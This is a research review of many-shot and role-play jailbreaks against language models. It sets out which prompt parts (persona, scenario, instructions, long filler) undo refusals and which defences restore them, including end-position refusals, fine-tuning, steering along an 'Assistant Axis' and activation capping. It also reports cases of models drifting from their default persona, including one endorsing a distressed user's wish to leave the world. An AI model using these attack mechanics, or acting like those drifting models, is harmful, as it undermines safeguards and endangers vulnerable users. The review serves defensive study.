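Bigelow and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the supposed prior. They combined examples with activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, in this case one associated with the target persona. They proposed that steering shifts the prior log odds by a fixed amount, and that evidence from examples accumulates more slowly than their number:

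log odds = b + a·m + γ·n^s, with s below 1

Here b is the prior log odds, m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect per unit. γ sets the weight of the evidence, and s sets how quickly additional examples lose value. They fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers on five questionnaires, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism, with up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

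In the worked example, the correction raises the number of examples needed to pass even odds from 14 to 177, which is much closer to the numbers that worked on Claude 2.0. This calculation keeps the prior odds at 1 to 10,000 and still lets the first example double them, but sets s to 0.5, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic. Making the prior odds ten times lower now adds 99 examples instead of three. If evidence accumulates this slowly, training that only lowers the prior is much more useful than the toy model suggests.

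The formula doesn't reproduce the power law that Anil and colleagues report. It makes the log odds depend on a power of n, so −log P falls faster than any power of n when n is large. The two curves may be hard to tell apart over a hundred or so examples. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted average behaviour, considered only two alternatives at a time and used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Very strong steering stopped having the predicted effect, and in one further model steering had no clear effect. Because the formula also fits the switched sentiment labels, its success supports a Bayesian description of learning from examples in general, but it can't show that the model infers a character.

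### When the examples show nothing

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the speaker-inference account. The researchers filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) in Llama and Qwen models, then asked 50 harmful questions that the models would normally refuse. Context length mattered more than the number of examples, and their topic made little difference. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Even meaningless placeholder text could work. Such text gives no basis for inferring a permissive speaker, so long contexts must also weaken refusals in some other way.

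But Kim and colleagues always paired filler with an instruction. In their main experiments, it was "Secret Role", one of two instructions they describe as malicious. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The malicious instruction could have supplied the permissive persona while the filler made the models less able to resist it. If so, these results reflect the combined effect of instruction and length.

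The comparison with a base model suggests another possible explanation. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B behaved as the Bayesian account predicts, giving way to harmful examples but not to harmless ones. The post-trained version showed the reverse pattern. Meta has reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, which may have taught the model to recognise a run of harmful exchanges as an attack without protecting it against other long contexts. If so, speaker inference could explain how examples affect a base model but be a poor guide to the weaknesses that remain after post-training.

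### Training a model to resist

Anthropic said in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, its post about the original study, that it was publishing the problem to speed up work on a solution and had already put some mitigations in place. Later work suggests that training can help more than Anil and colleagues found. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks in which the assistant recovers and replies properly at the end. Panickssery had also worked on the original study.

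After 48 harmful examples, the original model responded appropriately to 54% or 56% of harmful requests in one dataset, depending on which of two judge models graded the replies. The fine-tuned model did so 98% of the time. In the insults test, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate replies from 3–4% to 97–100%. It also weakened the effect of adding examples, and on some datasets additional examples no longer made a harmful reply more likely.

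Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data, which included attacks with disguised labels for the user's and the assistant's turns. The number of examples in the training attacks may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and tested with no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30, so they tested whether resistance extended to longer attacks than the model had seen. Ackerman and Panickssery could not test hundreds of examples because Llama's context window is limited to 8,192 tokens. From the remaining slope on one dataset, they estimate that jailbreaks might reappear at about 256 examples.

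They also tried removing the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, which a company can do before its model reads a message. This raised appropriate responses in the dataset of harmful requests to 99%, but left the insults test at 27% or 46%. They acknowledge that it may have worked partly because a small model has trouble following a dialogue with unfamiliar labels. Fine-tuning the model to resist a permissive persona didn't harm its ability to learn a new task from examples, and it reduced unnecessary refusals. But it also changed the default persona's manner somewhat, and judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one in long, harmless conversations.

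### Whether good examples restore the default

Examples of refusal did little to protect the default persona against examples of compliance in a test by Anil and colleagues. Putting 20 refusals before an attack with 205 harmful examples reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning to the model, placed partly before the attack and partly after it, reduced the rate to 2%. The researchers didn't measure how often the warning would make the model refuse harmless requests.

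Position seems to explain much of the difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested SafeEnd, a defence that adds one fixed example of a refused request. They moved this example to different places in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often a many-shot attack succeeded on HarmBench.

| Position of the refusal example | Success rate of the attack |
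|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

One refusal at the end therefore did far more than 20 at the beginning had done for Claude 2.0. The defence also reduced the attack's success rate from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It remained effective as Chen and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 32 to 256. The paper gives inconsistent example counts for some of the undefended rates, but the gap between the two positions is too large for this to matter much.

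It seems unlikely that the added example simply distracts the model from the final request, because the models still answered harmless requests almost as well as before. Llama's score on a set of maths problems, for instance, went from 78.1 to 77.8. Its rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another.

Chen and colleagues explain the defence by comparing in-context learning to temporary fine-tuning. They found that as harmful examples accumulated, a model's activations for the same harmful request moved away from those typical of harmful requests and towards those typical of harmless ones. They argue that a refusal pushes the activations back strongly because post-training has concentrated refusals in a small region. But this doesn't explain why the same refusal has so little effect at the beginning. The simple Bayesian model can't explain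 it either, because it ignores the order of the evidence. A version that allowed the speaker to change partway through would do better, since the latest exchange would then be the best evidence of who is speaking now.

So a refusal can have much more effect than a harmful example, but only if it comes at the end of the prompt. A company can always add text after a user's message, which makes the end a good position for a defence. Opening examples that set up a persona lack this advantage because everything after them is closer to the reply. None of these studies varied the number of refusals at the end, so they don't show how many harmful examples one refusal can offset. They also counted only harmful answers, which doesn't show whether the default persona had returned. To test that, an experimenter could fill the context with psychopathic questionnaire answers, add a single refusal of a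 dangerous request, and see whether the model still agreed with the next callous statement.

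## Which part of a role-play prompt undoes a refusal

A role-play jailbreak usually contains more than a character. A prompt for Vera's fake rival offer for the boat might describe Vera, place the request inside a story about a negotiation exercise, and end with instructions on content and layout. If the model then writes the offer, the character may have had little to do with it. Shah and colleagues compared complete persona prompts with bare questions, so their experiments can't show how much the character contributed. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) separated role-play prompts into parts and tested those parts.

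### Eight versions of each prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. Each had a persona with an assignment, a scenario that introduced the request, and closing instructions about the task, rules and format. Including or omitting each of these three parts gives eight versions of a prompt, from the bare request to the full role-play. The harmful requests came from two public sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless twin with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

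The full prompts removed nearly all refusals. Across models and benchmarks, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the bare requests, but only 0% to 10.4% of the same requests inside a full prompt, averaged over the four prompts. This first comparison has two flaws. The Llama and Qwen models received a system message calling them a helpful assistant with the bare requests but not with the role-play prompts, so the role-play condition also lacked a reminder of the default persona. For three of the models, a keyword screen was used to count refusals, and it seems to have missed many. By that count, Gemma refused 52.7% of bare AdvBench requests, but when judge models were used in a later run on about half of those requests, the rate was 98.8%.

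The eight-version experiment avoids both problems because it treated the system message the same way throughout and used judge models to read the answers. An answer counted as harmful only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful aim. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

| Parts of the prompt | Refusals | Harmful-response rate |
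|---|---|---|
| None (bare request) | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No part of the prompt undid many refusals by itself. When the prompt only told these models who they were, with no story or instructions, they still refused nearly everything they had refused before.

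### How much the persona text adds

Across all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the harmful-response rate by an average of 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4, but that figure understates the persona's effect because the scenario and instructions had already produced most of the harmful answers. In the three-model results, adding the persona to the scenario alone raised the rate by 31.2 points.

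A fairer comparison averages each part's contribution over the six possible orders of adding the parts. For the table's 66.3-point rise in harmful responses, the instructions account for 27.4 points, the scenario for 23.6 and the persona for 15.3. For the 73.6-point fall in refusals, the scenario accounts for 31.7 points, the instructions for 23.1 and the persona for 18.8. The persona contributes least to both changes, but still about a quarter of each.

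Compared with the other parts of the prompt, the instructions matter more for producing harmful responses than for reducing refusals. When the prompt already contained the scenario, adding either the persona or the instructions led to almost the same refusal rate, but the instructions produced more harmful answers (65.8% against 50.5%). The instructions probably made answers more specific, which turns a vague reply into a harmful one without reducing refusals further.

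The persona's contribution is also the least certain. The judges marked about 16% of their labels as uncertain, and most of those labels were "harmful". Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects as if every uncertain label, and every label of "neither", were wrong in the least favourable direction. The effects of the scenario and the instructions would shrink to 9.9 and 17.9 points, while the persona's 12.4-point increase would become a 26.5-point decrease. The errors are unlikely to all go in that direction, but nobody had checked a representative sample of the labels by hand.

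A more basic problem with treating these numbers as the effect of a character is that the experiment removed the persona text, but the rest of the prompt may still imply a persona. A request embedded in a military briefing, with instructions for a report, suggests that a military analyst is writing the answer, just as a job title would. The 65.8% rate for scenario and instructions shows that the prompt didn't have to name a persona, but the models may still have adopted one instead of answering as the default assistant.

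A persona can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that gives models social roles such as mother or judge. With DeepSeek-V3, it reduced unsafe outputs on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreak attempts, from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also uses critics with assigned roles to refine the answers, so the role prompt may account for only part of the reduction. Still, whether a persona weakens refusals presumably depends on which character it describes.

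### Harm at the request and at the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues also averaged a model's activations over the harmful requests and over their harmless twins, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference shows how the model's internal state changes when a request is harmful. They calculated it first for bare requests, to get a reference direction, and then for the same requests inside a role-play prompt. They scored how strong the role-play difference was along the reference direction, where 1 means as strong as for bare requests and a score near 0 means that almost none of it remains along that direction.

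They took this score at two places. They call it harmfulness retention when it covers the words of the request, and refusal transfer when it covers the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the last input before the model starts to write. The table gives the ranges for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 on AdvBench, in the last quarter of each network's layers.

| Outcome under role-play | Score at the request | Score at the start of the answer |
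|---|---|---|
| Role-play undid the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The refusal survived | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

The score at the request is nearly the same whether or not the refusal survives, but the score at the start of the answer is two to three times as high when it does. HarmBench gave the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. Qwen3 had no surviving refusals to compare. In the other models, some prompts left only a handful of surviving refusals, but the gap remained when Chowdhury and colleagues excluded the small groups and used a common reference for both outcomes.

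The scores are low at the start of the answer because the difference is smaller and its direction has changed. In Llama, when role-play had undone the refusal, the difference there shrank to 29% of its usual size, and its cosine with the reference (1 for the same direction, 0 for an unrelated one) was 0.47. At the request, the difference kept 99% of its size and had a cosine of 0.81.

Part of this contrast arises because the models process text from left to right, which prevents closing instructions from affecting the activations at an earlier request. Harmful and harmless twins also contain different words, so some of the difference at the request may reflect vocabulary rather than recognition of harm.

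Other work gives better evidence that models represent harm separately from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether a request was harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions diverge in certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which would allow a prompt to activate one without the other. The paper reports that fine-tuning models to couple the directions makes them safer without reducing their general abilities.

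To test whether the weakened difference matters, Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing part at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. With the best settings, Llama again refused every request it had stopped refusing under role-play. For Qwen3, the same kind of repair raised refusals on AdvBench by 99.2 points with the security-exercise prompt but by only 0.2 points with the military one. These are best cases because the researchers designed and tested the repair on the same requests.

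They then tried reversing the average effect of a single part of the prompt, using one set of requests to design the edit and another to test it. Without the persona text, reversing the scenario's effect reduced harmful responses by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, but it also raised refusals of the matching harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Gemma then refused nearly everything, so the edit had not restored its ability to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

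A more selective edit worked better. It changed three of Llama's attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another. The edit reduced harmful responses by 56.2 points and increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it in one model with one role-play prompt, and most of the test requests had appeared in their earlier analyses.

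### Suspended refusals or new values

These results suggest that a model in character still detects the harm in a request, but that this no longer determines its answer. That seems more like a suspended refusal than a new set of values, but the activations alone are weak evidence for it, because a villain can recognise harm too. A thoroughly ruthless Vera knows that the rival offer is a lie and sends it anyway. A model that had adopted her values should still detect the lie but no longer object to telling it, so its activations might look much like the ones Chowdhury and colleagues measured.

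The content of the prompts is a better reason to think that the refusals were suspended. The prompts cast the model as an analyst, an officer, a security tester or a historian, and none of these roles requires wanting the requested harm. The scenario and instructions were also effective without any persona text. The models had few new values to adopt, and a default assistant that believed the story might have helped for its usual reasons. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about characters whose values favor harm, such as the aggressive propagandists that Shah and colleagues used.

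One result doesn't fit the idea that these prompts simply lift refusals. When Chowdhury and colleagues put the harmless twins inside the military and security prompts without the persona text, the judges labelled between 32.2% and 43.4% of the answers harmful, depending on the model. Lifting a refusal shouldn't make answers to harmless requests harmful. The story seems to have supplied a harmful aim, as the personas used by Shah and colleagues often did. Adding the persona text lowered these rates, from 39.7% to 32.8% in Llama and from 43.4% to 29.3% in Qwen 2.5, so the character doesn't appear to be the cause. Nobody had independently checked that the twins were harmless, but two twins known to be faulty made almost no difference to the results.

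This also makes the activation measure harder to interpret. The difference between twins can shrink because harmful requests start to look harmless to the model, or because harmless ones start to look like more of the same task. Chowdhury and colleagues measured only the difference, which doesn't show how much the activations for each kind of request changed.

Researchers can also study the gap between recognising harm and refusing by reading a model's written reasoning. In *Knowing-but-doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) observed models that acknowledged a request's risks in their reasoning but complied anyway while playing a role. They describe this as moral disengagement, a psychology term for the ways people excuse themselves from standards they still hold. The comparison fits a suspended refusal well, but a sentence admitting a risk can also be a formality, and a character who doesn't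 care about the risk could write it too.

Models may show the same gap without playing a character. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports how often open-weight models identified a practice as harmful and still gave guidance on it when asked in operational terms. The rate ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for surveillance. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), reasoning models that did badly on safety tests had a strong internal refusal signal while reasoning, but it dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Role-play may therefore exploit an existing weak connection between recognising harm and refusing.

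It is unclear how far the relay result applies to current models, which usually reason before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that refusal in ordinary chat models is determined at the boundary between prompt and response, where Chowdhury and colleagues took their second measurement, but that in reasoning models it can be determined anywhere in the reasoning. When Chowdhury and colleagues turned on Qwen3's reasoning, the full prompts still produced harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests, but they took their measurement before the reasoning began.

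Model size may matter more. With the security-exercise prompt, Llama 3.1 70B still refused 64.8% of AdvBench requests, while the 8B version refused 8.5%. When the larger model did comply, it showed the same weakening at the start of the answer.

### A separate persona direction

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) suggests that role-play does more than suspend a refusal. The study worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model that carries information forward in a running state and has no attention heads. Its defence detects a harmful prompt and then strengthens the refusal direction while the model writes. This reduced the success rate of an attack with no character from 98.0% to 5.0%, and of one that used a fictional frame from 87.0% to 16.5%. The defence was less effective against persona role-play, where the attack's success rate fell from 81.5%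 to 30.0%.

With the defence, 169 of 200 answers to the role-play attack opened with a refusal or disclaimer, up from 13 without it, but some then drifted back into harmful advice. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to the persona, which remains in the context and pulls the answer back as the model continues to write. If role-play had only suppressed the refusal, restoring it should have worked about as well as it did against the other attacks.

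The researchers then looked for a persona direction, which they defined as the change that the role-play text makes to the activations for a harmful request. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the researchers strengthened refusal, suppressed the persona direction, or did both. The Mistral 7B column is for a stronger attack that uses a Machiavellian character.

| Defence | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mistral 7B |
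|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona direction | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

The combination did much better than either change alone, so the role-play text must have added something that a stronger refusal couldn't overcome. The evidence doesn't show that this was a persona, because Bosco and Srinivasan derived the direction from the whole role-play text. The direction could therefore include the effects of story and instructions, which Chowdhury and colleagues carefully separated. It is also much narrower than a measure of distance from the default persona based on many characters.

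How separate the persona and refusal directions are also depends on where in the model they are measured. In Mistral and Llama, they were almost unrelated in the output of the attention layers but strongly aligned in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Suppressing the persona in the residual stream also cancelled the added refusal, and the attack on Mistral then succeeded every time. The combined defence did not transfer to two models with other architectures.

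The two studies mostly agree on the recognition of harm. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector, which reads activations, could usually still identify a harmful request inside a role-play prompt. The one clear exception was the model RWKV-6, where wrapping harmful requests in a DAN prompt reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero. The detector may have missed a signal that was still present.

Suppressing the persona direction alone barely helped either model. If that direction does capture the character, removing a permissive persona isn't enough to restore the default persona's refusals.

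## Measuring how far a model has moved from its default persona

Measuring how far a model in character has moved from its default persona requires a scale built from many characters. Lu and colleagues built one, which they call the Assistant Axis, and used it to follow models through attacks and ordinary conversations. The persona direction that Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed can't measure this movement because it came from the text of particular attacks.

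### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, ranging from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each role, and the researchers combined every prompt with 240 questions that characters would answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role from each of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that they also tested against persona attacks. A judge model picked out the responses in which the tested model had taken on the role.

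At each layer, a model's activations for every word or word fragment are a list of several thousand numbers. Lu and colleagues took these lists from a middle layer and averaged them over all the responses the model gave in a particular role. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one question and keeps what the responses have in common, so the resulting "role vector" roughly represents the character.

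Role vectors can differ in thousands of ways, and principal component analysis is a standard method for finding the few that account for most of the variation. It finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. With people's body measurements, the first direction would probably be overall size. With the role vectors, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues call the space of these variations persona space.

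The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It runs from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The researchers hadn't included the default assistant persona in the analysis. When they located it afterwards, it was almost at the consultants' end of the first component and much nearer the middle of the other components. The largest difference between the characters these models play therefore seems to be how much they resemble the usual assistant. The choice of data may have contributed to this, because a role that a model played fully in some responses and only partly in others could supply two vectors, and in the partial versions the model still called itself an AI.

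The axis itself is a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default persona − average of all fully played roles

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers. If the default persona averaged (6, 3) and the roles averaged (2, 3), the axis would be (4, 0), and a response's position along it, called its projection, would depend only on the first number. Characters at (2, 9) and (2, −9) would have the same projection even though their second numbers were far apart.

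The axis is defined so that the default persona scores higher than the average role, so that difference isn't a finding. But the axis points in much the same direction as the first component, which was computed without the default persona. The exact list of roles also seems to matter little. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the English axis for Qwen from 30 roles and 50 questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 would be a perfect match.

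Much of the axis probably existed before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. The assistant seems to build on helpful human characters the model learned in pretraining, with the idea of being an AI added later.

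### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether this direction helps produce characters or only distinguishes them. They steered the models along it and repeated the persona attacks that had produced harmful responses at rates of 65.3% to 88.5%. Steering towards the assistant end significantly lowered those rates. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model answered a safer version of the question. For example, Llama had recommended vandalism and cyberattacks against harmful businesses when playing an eco-extremist. After steering, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators.

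Yoo and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different role-play jailbreak, which they translated into nine languages. Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests without steering, 22.9% with strong steering towards the assistant end and 57.7% with steering away from it. Steering away may have had the smaller effect because the jailbreak had already moved the model most of the way in that direction.

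Steering away from the assistant had more striking effects on what models said about themselves. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end, including researcher, lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, models usually played these roles while still calling themselves AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said an Alibaba laboratory had developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the debugger role, steering changed the name it gave from Qwen to Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

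When steered away from the default persona, Qwen was the most likely to claim to have a human life, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did each about equally often. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma both produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. The far end of the axis represents an average of many unlike characters, so steering a model there doesn't give it any particular character's values. Llama also often took on a human persona without steering, such as when it was told to be a planner and introduced itself as Ethan Thompson.

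### Where a trusted researcher would lie

These results are partly encouraging for anyone who wants a model to act as a careful, trusted researcher. The role moves the model only a short way from its default, so it needn't lose much of what post-training added. When Llama was playing a researcher and was asked who it was, it still answered as an assistant. It described a professional who gathers and evaluates information, then added that it had no personal experiences and relied on its training data.

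For the same reason, the axis is a poor way to check whether a model is still playing the researcher. If the model reverted to the default assistant halfway through a long project, its projection might hardly change. The result also concerns only a generic researcher. Models steered away from the default claimed to have human lives, so a faithful imitation of a particular person, with a name, a past and strong opinions, would probably lie further from the default than "researcher" does.

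Being close to the assistant end doesn't guarantee good judgement either. One of the persona attacks casts the model as a stubborn scientist who rejects contrary evidence, then asks how to design an experiment that confirms a hypothesis. In this role, Llama normally recommends cherry-picking participants and manipulating the data. When steered towards the assistant end, it dropped these suggestions and adopted a bland, professional tone, but it still described an experiment meant to prove the hypothesis. The scale may not clearly distinguish a careful researcher from a merely respectable one.

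A conscientious persona doesn't necessarily make a model refuse more. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards conscientiousness moved its activations away from the direction associated with refusal, and did so more than steering towards any other personality trait the paper examined. The paper limits this finding to that model, and combinations of traits in a Qwen model didn't follow such a simple pattern. Someone who gives a model a conscientious persona would still have to test its refusals separately.

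### Movement without an attacker

Lu and colleagues also measured persona drift, their term for unrequested movement away from the default persona. Three frontier models took turns playing human users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each target model. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. The target models had no system prompt or assigned character.

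All three models stayed close to the default during coding. Writing also had little effect, except in Gemma, which drifted somewhat, probably when users asked for a particular literary voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three moved well away from the default, whichever model played the user. The messages that preceded the lowest projections included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experience, and complaints that it was still hiding behind its training. Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept the models near the assistant end.

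To find out what determined a model's position, Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a numerical summary of its meaning and used that to predict the projection of the next response. The predictions had an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The same summaries barely predicted how much the projection had changed since the previous response (R² of 0.10). They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

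That may be right, and would fit the earlier finding that a refusal protects a model best when it comes just before the reply. But a message about a broken Python script also shows that the whole conversation is about coding, so the topic could account for some of the predictive power. Giving a model the same message after several different conversations would separate the two explanations.

Work on a smaller model suggests how emotion might have this effect. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler components called features. One feature was active when the model wrote as an immersed character and mostly inactive when it wrote as the assistant. It appeared in only 4.3% of the default assistant's replies overall, but in up to 23% of replies to users who expressed stress. In some of those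 replies, the assistant added stage directions or became theatrical without a role-play prompt. Suppressing the feature restored its usual manner. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar shift built up over several turns.

The finding that coding keeps models close to their default persona may not hold for the long sessions in which programmers now use them. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real coding session of 9,643 steps, stopped it at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as their favourite programming language. A model typically answered that it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but might choose Python after the real session. In 17 of the 23 models, scores for assistant-like manner fell by at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale, and the shift usually appeared early.

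Ding and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict that of Lu and colleagues, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while a model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work and judged answers to personal questions. In Ding and colleagues' larger study of 57 sessions, the size of the shift also depended heavily on the judge, and the averages from five judge models differed even in direction. Answers to questions about identity barely changed. The models became more willing to state preferences, which is a change of manner and tells us little about their values.

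### Distance from the default and harmful answers

To test whether drift affects safety as well as style, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question, recorded the model's projection, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. Projections further from the default were associated with more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in harm that distance accounts for, about 15% to 27%.

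Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end, but further out their frequency depended on the character. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the default, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection therefore shows that the model has left its usual character, but not what has replaced it. Vera, the ruthless negotiator, could have the same projection as a scrupulously honest negotiator.

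Another direction may distinguish an angel from a demon. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) compares personas chosen for being harmful or harmless, and the first principal component of these personas separates the two groups cleanly. The default assistant lies near the harmless group. The harmful personas vary more than the harmless ones, so "harmful" covers many different characters even on this scale.

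In longer conversations, drift sometimes coincided with serious failures. Qwen told a simulated user they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind, although the user had mentioned that their family was worried about them. Llama began presenting itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. In both conversations, the projection fell as the replies got worse. Lu and colleagues report these as individual cases, which don't show how often such failures happen.

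### The pull back towards the default

Models also move back toward the default persona without being told to. In one test by Lu and colleagues, a role-play jailbreak cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading. The projection fell, and Qwen began giving unethical advice. The projection fell again when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent. But it rose when the user asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough of these, it was back in the assistant's range, even though the jailbreak was still in the context. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier, but when the user now asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

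Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, saw the same tendency on a larger scale. They used system prompts to give seven models fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and continued the dialogues for more than 100 rounds. Over time, the models stayed in character less well, and their answers on a personality test became more like those they gave with no persona. This happened faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself. The models in character at first complied with harmful requests more often than the default persona did, but their refusal rate approached the default's as the conversations went on.

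A character may fade because a distant system prompt loses its influence on the model. That doesn't so easily explain why safety improves, since long stretches of filler weakened refusals in the many-shot experiments by Kim and colleagues. The kind of text in the context evidently matters as well as its length. During post-training, a model mostly handled ordinary requests as an assistant, and such requests seem to bring that persona back.

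Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a fault in the software behind Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software sent Paul's description in the system prompt only when a session began, though the model could still read the earlier conversation. After even one automated status check, the agent often spoke of Paul as someone else. In tests with different numbers of checks, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the description on every turn. When a lively conversation with a person replaced the status check, the agent didn't start treating Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions.

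Agents sometimes returned to the default persona without visible signs. Among 18 agents that had gone wrong and then seemed to recover, only one still identified primarily as Paul when asked who was speaking. Most said they were Claude. Restoring the character's description brought Paul back. The software's own system prompt may have contributed to the change, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. It does show that a frontier model can stop being a character even with that character's whole history in its context.

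The default persona may return so readily because role-play never fully removes it. Danilov and colleagues gave Gemma four roles: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of responses in every role, as it was for the default assistant. Features related to being an AI also stayed active to varying degrees. Characters in the model's stories mostly lacked these features. The teacher was closest to the assistant in style, which fits the position of researcher and lawyer on the axis. On this evidence, a role-play persona is partly the assistant with a different voice and subject matter, at least in a small model with very short role prompts.

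### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant can damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that acts only when the projection is too low. They call it activation capping, although it sets a floor:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the threshold. If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 2, the difference is −3, and subtracting −3 times the axis raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is positive, so the minimum is 0 and the projection stays at 7. The parts of the activations that don't lie along the axis stay the same.

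The researchers tried several thresholds and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best settings reduced harmful responses to persona attacks by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives roughly 50%. In the troubling conversations, capping led Llama to treat the distressed user's messages as signs of a crisis and stopped Qwen from encouraging the other user's delusions.

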